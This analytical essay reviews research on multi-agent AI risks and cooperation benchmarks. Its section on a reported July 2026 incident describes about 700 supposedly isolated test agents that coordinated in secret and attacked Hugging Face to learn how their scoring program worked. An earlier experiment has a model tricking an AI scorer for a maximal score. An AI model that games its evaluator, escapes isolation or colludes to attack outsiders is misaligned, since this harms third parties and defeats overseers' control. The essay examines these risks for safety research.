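Hammond and colleagues do not set out one continuous argument from small failures to catastrophe, but one can arrange their examples in that order.

There is real-world evidence for the local failures. In 2017 German petrol stations began to use pricing programs that respond to competitors and other conditions. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the programs learned to collude. The firms need not have intended this, since a program designed to increase profit may settle on high prices without being instructed to. The harm, however, was limited to drivers paying more for petrol.

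A failure can grow if the agent responsible has many copies. Training a leading model already costs so much that few companies can afford it, but copying the finished model is cheap. Hammond and colleagues expect many future agents to run on a few similar models, though they note that newer developers had recently built competitive models for less.

Copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three independent inspectors each miss one dangerous item in a hundred. Only about one in a million will get past all three. Three copies of one inspector may all miss the same one in a hundred, in which case the second and third add no protection.

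The evidence that failures can spread through large groups of advanced agents comes from simulations. In the experiment with the malicious image, Gu and colleagues (2024) simulated a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed to reach them all grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every affected agent passed the image to one new agent at each step, for example, the number affected would double each time, and 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. A real network would probably contain a mixture of models and defences, which should slow the spread.

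Hammond and colleagues ran a milder experiment of their own, in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as a humorous one and one for teenagers. After every rewrite, it answered ten factual questions about each article. It answered about 96 per cent correctly at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. The researchers describe this as a spread of falsehoods and bias, but the test cannot distinguish false statements from missing facts, and a humorous version of a story may leave some facts out.

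Similarity between agents can also be useful. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself in a single prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. But this reasoning may also help copies collude if it helps them cooperate.

Errors do more damage when agents control systems that many people depend on. The closest observed case is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs did not cause the crash but made it worse. These programs were much simpler than language-model agents. Hammond and colleagues expect advanced agents to spread into energy and transport networks, but a comparable collapse there is conjecture. Financial markets also offer a partial remedy, because exchanges can halt trading automatically when prices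 move too sharply.

The worst outcomes would probably involve governments and armed forces. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language-model agents in charge of eight simulated countries, and all five models they tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start. The study tested models of that time in a game, so it doesn't show how a government would use them. Governments may still have a reason to reduce human control, because a threat is more believable if nobody can call it off.

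Keeping a person in charge may not be enough either. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to overrule the system and chose to trust it. This shows that human oversight can fail when there is little time, although the case involved only one automated system, not several AI agents failing together.

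The final step, from failures like these to a catastrophe, is conjecture. A disaster would not require every earlier step. Two governments using one agent each could blunder into a war, and correlated errors could black out a power grid without any conflict. One therefore cannot dismiss the danger by multiplying the probabilities of all the steps. But none of the observed cases came close to catastrophe, so they give little support for the claim that one is likely.

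### How much catastrophe the authors claim

Hammond and colleagues are more restrained than the words "catastrophic risk" suggest. They note that concerns about AI range from biased hiring to existential catastrophe, but cover only risks that arise with more than one agent, which excludes the alignment of a single system. They say they use real events, earlier research or new experiments wherever possible, instead of "merely hypothetical speculation".

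They mention speculative work on existential risk, including two works Critch co-wrote. They call the stories of possible catastrophes in those works illuminating but aim for "more concrete examples at a more modest scale". In their conclusion, they acknowledge that most of the risks they describe have not yet emerged. They also say they have almost entirely left out the benefits of multi-agent systems.

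In the report, Hammond and colleagues mostly present catastrophe as the worst in a range of outcomes. They call the possible results catastrophic when they discuss financial markets, automated retaliation and attacks that spread through a network. They also write that aligned agents with very similar goals may produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". They claim only that this could happen, and say researchers need new tests to find out how likely and severe the risks are.

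Security research probably contributed to this way of writing. The section that Schroeder de Witt led explains that a security perspective means considering worst cases, which also suits the study of extreme risks. Researchers will describe disasters more often when they look for worst cases than when they measure average results, even if they think disaster is no more likely than before.

A note on the report's title page warns that "authorship does not entail endorsement of all claims in the report", so the number of authors does not show how many people expect a catastrophe. The list of who did what is a better but imperfect guide to individual views. Foerster's section, on miscoordination, has perhaps the mildest outlook, because it predicts that the problem will ease.

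### Eighteen challenges and a defence of open models

Ten months earlier, several of the same Oxford researchers had contributed to a broader list of safety problems, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). It set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. The lead author, Usman Anwar, was at Cambridge. Six co-authors gave Oxford as their affiliation, including Hammond and Schroeder de Witt, with Torr and Foerster as advisers.

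One of the 18 challenges is that individually safe agents may not form a safe group. It covers correlated failures, collusion, and the "unclear applicability" of multi-agent reinforcement learning research to language models. Three researchers who had worked on the StarCraft benchmark therefore co-wrote a paper that questioned how far results from their earlier field would apply to language models.

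Anwar and colleagues prioritized problems that are "not speculative" and that bear on current or forthcoming models. They also recommended their list to readers who want interesting technical problems but are not mainly motivated by safety. A researcher could work on these problems without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

Schroeder de Witt, Torr and Foerster also co-wrote two papers in 2024 in favour of open-source generative AI, which includes models that anyone can download and modify. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, April 2024) argued for responsible open release in the near and medium term, and warned that the tighter regulation some leading AI companies wanted would probably endanger open-source development. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, May 2024)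 extended the argument to more capable future models and concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

This position partly conflicts with the 2025 report. Hammond and colleagues point out that open-source agents may be hard to control after release. In the vulnerable-code experiment, the researchers combined Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2, a downloadable Meta model whose safeguards they had bypassed. However, open models could make correlated failures less likely if they led to a greater variety of agents, though they could make them more likely if everyone adopted the same model.

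A person can consistently support open models and study the risks of interacting agents. It would be harder to support the open release of more capable models while expecting them to cause a catastrophe soon. The three Oxford researchers therefore probably did not expect such a catastrophe in 2024, although co-authors need not agree with every sentence of a paper. In his 2023 interview, Foerster worried about AI systems exchanging information that people could not understand, which is a concern about oversight rather than a forecast of disaster. Whiteson did not co-author any of these works, so they are not evidence of his view of extreme risk.

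### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, a large group of advanced agents cooperated without permission during a test that was not designed to study collusion. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

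Nobody had asked the agents to work together. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

This is collusion in the 2025 scheme, because the people running the test did not want the agents to cooperate. The agents divided up the work, and one assigned work to many others. Some put their own results at risk to gather information for the group. METR found that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues had no example of collective agency among advanced agents, and the attack is at least a partial one.

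One of their experiments had hinted at this on a very small scale. They trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate other language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score them, it tricked the scorer in about 4 per cent of cases and got 1,000 out of 10. It never tried this when told that a person would score the reviews. The idea came from the training documents, though, so the experiment was weaker evidence of unplanned cheating than the events of July.

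The attack is also evidence that copies can make a problem larger. Many agents were trying to deceive the same scoring program, so a discovery by one was useful to hundreds. But the attack provides little evidence about coordination between strangers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an internal OpenAI model was the main one involved, while a second model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Most of the agents were therefore probably copies of one model, and they could send each other written messages, which Hanabi players cannot do.

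OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so those that took part were a small minority. The count does not show how the others would have behaved if they had come across the messages.

The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. All the agents belonged to one company, so this was not a conflict between powerful principals. The agents were apparently trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is only partly reassuring, because agents attacked a real company to get a test result, and some joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

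The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study and left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. Greenblatt notes that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or the full extent of the security breach. Their findings therefore cannot establish how much damage the agents did or could have done.

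According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether its training had reinforced the behaviour. The answers would be better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than the number of agents involved. Another of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. It is reasonable to call the attack a major warning, since hundreds of agents organised it and nobody had planned it, but the July evidence is too narrow to support the forecast that it might be the last.

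## What a score on a cooperation test says about safety

Hammond and colleagues distinguish agents that fail to cooperate from agents that cooperate against everyone else. Most cooperation tests measure only whether the agents cooperate. An agent that scores higher may therefore be less likely to let its partners down but more likely to collude with them.

A higher score is evidence of safety only if it reflects real skill at working with others and the agent goes on using that skill outside the test without harming anyone else. An agent's inclination is what it tends to do with its skill, including whom it cooperates with and at whose expense. When all the players in a test share one reward, they have no reason to use their skill for anything but earning it, so the score is good evidence of how skilled they are but almost no evidence of their inclination.

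Suppose two companies sell bidding agents called Alpha and Beta. In a test, two copies of the same agent have to divide a list of jobs so that nobody does a job twice. Alpha and Beta each succeed 95 times out of 100. Two rival builders then use the agents to bid for a contract to repair a town's school roof, which either builder could do for £80,000. If both builders use Alpha, the agents bid against each other and the town pays a little over £80,000. If both use Beta, the agents treat the town's contracts as another list to divide. One bids £100,000, and the other bids £105,000 and waits for its turn to win. The town pays almost £20,000 more than it would have with Alpha, although Beta is doing what earned it a high score. The two agents scored the same because the test didn't measure how their cooperation affects anyone else.

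### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

Sometimes a score isn't even good evidence of skill. By 2022 the best learning methods won nearly every battle in most of the original StarCraft tasks. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) investigated what the agents had learned. Six of the eight authors, including Foerster and Whiteson, gave Oxford as an affiliation, and a seventh, Samvelyan, had led the original benchmark.

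Each original task starts with the same units in the same places. If nothing in a battle happens by chance, a team can win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, without reacting to anything. To test how far this would work, Ellis and colleagues trained two versions of their agents. One version received the usual information about nearby units, plus a clock. The other, which they call "open-loop", received only the clock and a label for the unit it controlled. The learning algorithm could still use the full state of the battle during training, as it normally does.

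With the learning method MAPPO, the blind agents did as well as the sighted ones on four tasks, including a battle in which each side had three Stalkers and five Zealots. On some harder tasks, such as 27 Marines against 30, the blind agents did clearly worse but still won often. The researchers then tried QMIX on the tasks that blind MAPPO agents had not fully solved, and found only four on which blind agents could not learn a good policy, including five Marines against six and the defence of the narrow passage.

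The agents still had a little information about where the enemies were, because the game showed them which actions were available and a unit can attack only an enemy within range. The experiment may therefore slightly understate how much the agents needed to see.

A second experiment supported the same conclusion. Ellis and colleagues trained a new network to predict the value that trained QMIX teams assigned to each situation. Knowing how long the battle had lasted was nearly enough to predict that value. When they hid everything except the time, the network's typical error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average value for most of a battle, and about 15 per cent at its peak.

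Ellis and colleagues made three main changes to the benchmark:

- They drew each team's unit types at random before every battle.
- They varied the starting positions, sometimes placing the learners opposite the enemy and sometimes surrounding them.
- They gave each type of unit its own sight and attack range, close to those in the real game.

After these changes, the blind agents could not learn a good policy on any task. Hiding everything but the time now added at least 12 percentage points to the prediction error on the tasks the researchers checked, compared with at most 7 in the original benchmark. The new tasks were also hard for sighted agents, which won roughly half of the battles between equal armies and very few of those in which 20 units faced 23.

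They also added a harder version in which agents need to share information. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, but in the recommended setting its teammates never can, even at close range. The first agent has to show them which enemy to attack through its own actions. QMIX and MAPPO did poorly at this, though they came close to solving some of the same tasks when every agent could see normally.

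Ellis and colleagues present these changes as repairs to a test of learning, and their experiments support that description. They make no claim about safety in their introduction or conclusion. A high win rate on SMACv2 is better evidence of skill than one on the original tasks, because a memorised routine no longer works. But it is no better as evidence that the agents are inclined to cooperate, because the teammates still share one reward and the only outsiders are enemies they are supposed to destroy.

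### A contest with strangers

The Melting Pot contest of 2023 came closer to testing whether agents were inclined to cooperate, because its games had mixed motives and unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which Foerster and Lewis Hammond co-wrote, defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". That definition covers both skill and inclination. The organisers hoped to "build consensus on metrics for cooperation", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page.

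The contest used four games, each with seven to sixteen players. In one, players meet to play rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In another, called Clean Up, everyone depends on cleaning that each player would rather leave to others. Entrants trained their agents on these games, and the organisers then placed them among unfamiliar agents that the organisers had trained separately. Some of these were conditional cooperators, such as one in Clean Up that cleaned only while others were cleaning.

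In "resident" scenarios, the entrant's agents were the majority and had to keep cooperation going when strangers arrived. In "visitor" scenarios, they were the minority and had to fit in. The final used 51 scenarios that the entrants had not seen in full and ran 80 games of each.

Of the 117 teams that entered, 23 reached the final, and eight of those scored higher than the best existing method. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using machine learning. These included a way to tell the team's own agents from strangers, and the team refined the rules by watching how they performed.

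The way the organisers calculated the score helps to explain this result. If $F$ is the group of $m$ agents that belong to the entrant, and $R_i$ is what player $i$ can expect to earn, then

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in F}R_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{social welfare}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i$$

where $N$ counts all the players, including the strangers. The definition of cooperative intelligence refers to social welfare, but the contest ranked teams by what their own agents earned. The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could do well while also helping others, but an agent could sometimes do well without helping them.

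Suppose two of an entrant's agents share some land with one stranger, and each of the three earns 10 points. The entrant's score is 10 and social welfare is 30. If the two agents get rid of the stranger and earn 12 points each, the score rises to 12 but social welfare falls to 24, so a team that wanted to win the contest should prefer the outcome with lower social welfare.

Trivedi and colleagues saw something similar in their recordings. In a game about territory, two agents from the same entrant worked together to kill the only stranger, then shared the territory. Like Beta in the bidding example, these agents could coordinate, but they did so at the stranger's expense. Across the leading teams, high scores often went with poor results for the strangers, and this pattern was worst among agents that followed hand-written rules.

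According to the NeurIPS programme, one aim of the contest was to find out how "current definitions of cooperative intelligence" would affect the solutions. The contest was very informative on this point. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare and ranked teams game by game, since the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. They also suggest measuring what happens to the strangers, which the contest did not use to pick its winners, and say this fits well with research on AI safety.

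### Scoring well when cooperation doesn't matter

The organisers had labelled every scenario with the cooperative abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used these labels to work out where each entry's points had come from. Their model treats an entry's expected result in a scenario as a product with one factor for each possible requirement:

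$$\Lambda=\prod_j\big[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho+\delta_j\,\theta_j\big]$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario requires ability $j$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\theta_j$ is the entry's estimated level of that ability, and $\rho$, the "base chance", represents how well the entry does when the ability is not needed. An entry with a high $\rho$ and a low $\theta$ for reciprocity does well except in scenarios that require reciprocity.

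Higher-scoring entries were clearly more likely to do well where cooperative abilities did not matter. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions than some that scored higher. Tešić and colleagues think the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage from scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

The labels limit what this analysis can establish. Some abilities were required in only a few scenarios, and some labels always appeared together, so nobody could separate their effects. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the original sixteen labels. They also estimated every ability from what the entrant's own agents earned. An entry whose agents earned more by bullying newcomers could therefore appear good at handling them.

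### Pubs, strikes and haggling

The next contest, in 2024, used language models and kept the same definition of cooperative intelligence, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* page. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The lead author, Chandler Smith, is Schroeder de Witt's doctoral student.

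Agents took part in five kinds of story, all in ordinary language. They chose a pub with friends who preferred different ones, haggled over the price of fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. A program called a game master determined what happened after each action. Every entrant had to use the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the scaffold around it.

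Smith and colleagues improved on the Melting Pot score, at least in principle. They describe scoring an agent by the proportion of players who adopt cooperative strategies, and they decided beforehand which strategies counted as cooperative. They also added some partners with whom cooperation was impossible, to check whether agents could avoid being exploited.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. On a scale where 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest, the average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, a standard "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

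The best agents differed most clearly from the baseline in their ability to persuade. A high score is therefore hard to treat as reassuring, because an agent that can talk reluctant workers into a strike that benefits them all can probably also talk people into things that benefit only the agent.

Smith and colleagues note that the results come from only 14 test scenarios, all of them in text, and that Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant answers. Gemma is also a small model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final. If performance drops that much between two versions of the same five stories, it could drop further in real use, where the situations, partners and stakes are all different.

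An agent might also recognise a test and cooperate because cooperation earns points. An agent like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which were trying to learn how a scoring program worked, could do this. Neither contest compared an agent's score with its later behaviour outside the games.

### Does the score just measure general ability?

A high score may also show only that a model is generally capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check safety benchmarks for this. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting capability improvements as progress in safety. This need not be deliberate, though they suggest researchers sometimes do it to appeal to funders.

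They began with a table of many language models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They put every test on the same scale, then calculated the weighted combination of tests that best captured the differences between models, known as the first principal component. For 26 models tuned for conversation, it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores, so one number summarised a model's general ability fairly well.

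They then ranked the models by that number and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means they are exactly reversed. Ren and colleagues considered anything below 40 per cent low. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average. Some of the results for conversational models follow. Higher scores always mean greater safety.

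| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is right in everyday situations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4 |
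| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. One was GPQA, which some researchers use in experiments on supervising very capable AI systems. Rosser and Foerster had used it as a test of ability, which seems more accurate.

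ETHICS measures whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS but did not behave better on the other two tests, which again shows the difference between skill and inclination. Ren and colleagues warn that other tests of behaviour may not follow this pattern, and recommend checking each one.

None of the benchmarks in the main analysis tests cooperation between agents, and neither contest can supply the missing evidence. The Melting Pot agents could play only the contest's games, so they have no scores in mathematics or medicine to compare with their contest scores. Every entrant in the Concordia contest used the same model. This made the comparison of scaffolds fair, since nobody could win just by using a better model, but it also means the results cannot show whether a better model would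 have scored higher without any new work on cooperation.

Tešić and colleagues address a related problem by using a base chance to separate points that required cooperative abilities from points that did not. But they compare scenarios for one entry at a time, whereas Ren and colleagues compare models with each other. Reasoning models score higher in Hanabi, which is a small hint that a cooperation score may partly track general ability.

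Even a full analysis would need careful interpretation. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with general ability does not make a benchmark good, since the benchmark may measure nothing useful. The correlation also depends on which models they compared, and those models are now old.

### Skill can still prevent accidents

A benchmark may track general ability and still measure something that matters for safety. Two self-driving cars making way for an ambulance, for example, need to avoid blocking each other. If better coordination makes them succeed more often, fewer patients will die on the way to hospital, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in the wrong hands.

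They mainly want safety researchers to work on problems that won't disappear anyway as models improve. This is a good reason not to prioritize a cooperation benchmark, but the accidents are still real. Solving a coordination problem two years early could prevent two years of accidents, provided the research doesn't bring forward the release of more dangerous systems, as Critch feared it might.

The accident argument works best when everyone affected wants the agents to coordinate. The drivers, the patient and the other people on the road all want the ambulance to get through. In the bidding example, coordination helps the builders but costs the town money. A score in a shared-reward game can therefore support a claim that the agents will cause fewer accidents of a particular kind, if the game resembles the real task closely enough, but not that they are safer in general.

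### What a convincing test would need

A test would have to include the town to distinguish Alpha from Beta. Testers should record what happens to people outside the group and report it separately from the agents' own results. Trivedi and colleagues' proposal to measure the strangers' earnings would be a good start.

Some scenarios should also make cooperation between the agents the wrong choice. An agent would do well in those by bidding independently or refusing a partner's invitation to fix the price. Without such scenarios, an agent that always cooperates would score highest. The testers would also need to include hostile partners, since an agent that anyone can exploit isn't safe for its own user.

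The testers would then have to rule out simpler explanations for a good result. They could hide what the partners are doing, as Ellis and colleagues did in StarCraft, and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the agents were not responding to their partners. They could also compare several scaffolds on one model, as in the Concordia contest, then run the same scaffold on many models to calculate how strongly the score correlates with general ability. If more capable models coordinate better but also fix prices more often, the testers should report both results.

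Finally, the testers would have to check their predictions against how the agents behave in use. Before any town used the agents, the testers could publish a forecast of how often Alpha and Beta would rig bids. They could then test the forecast in a limited trial with real contracts, with officials ready to cancel any suspicious bid.
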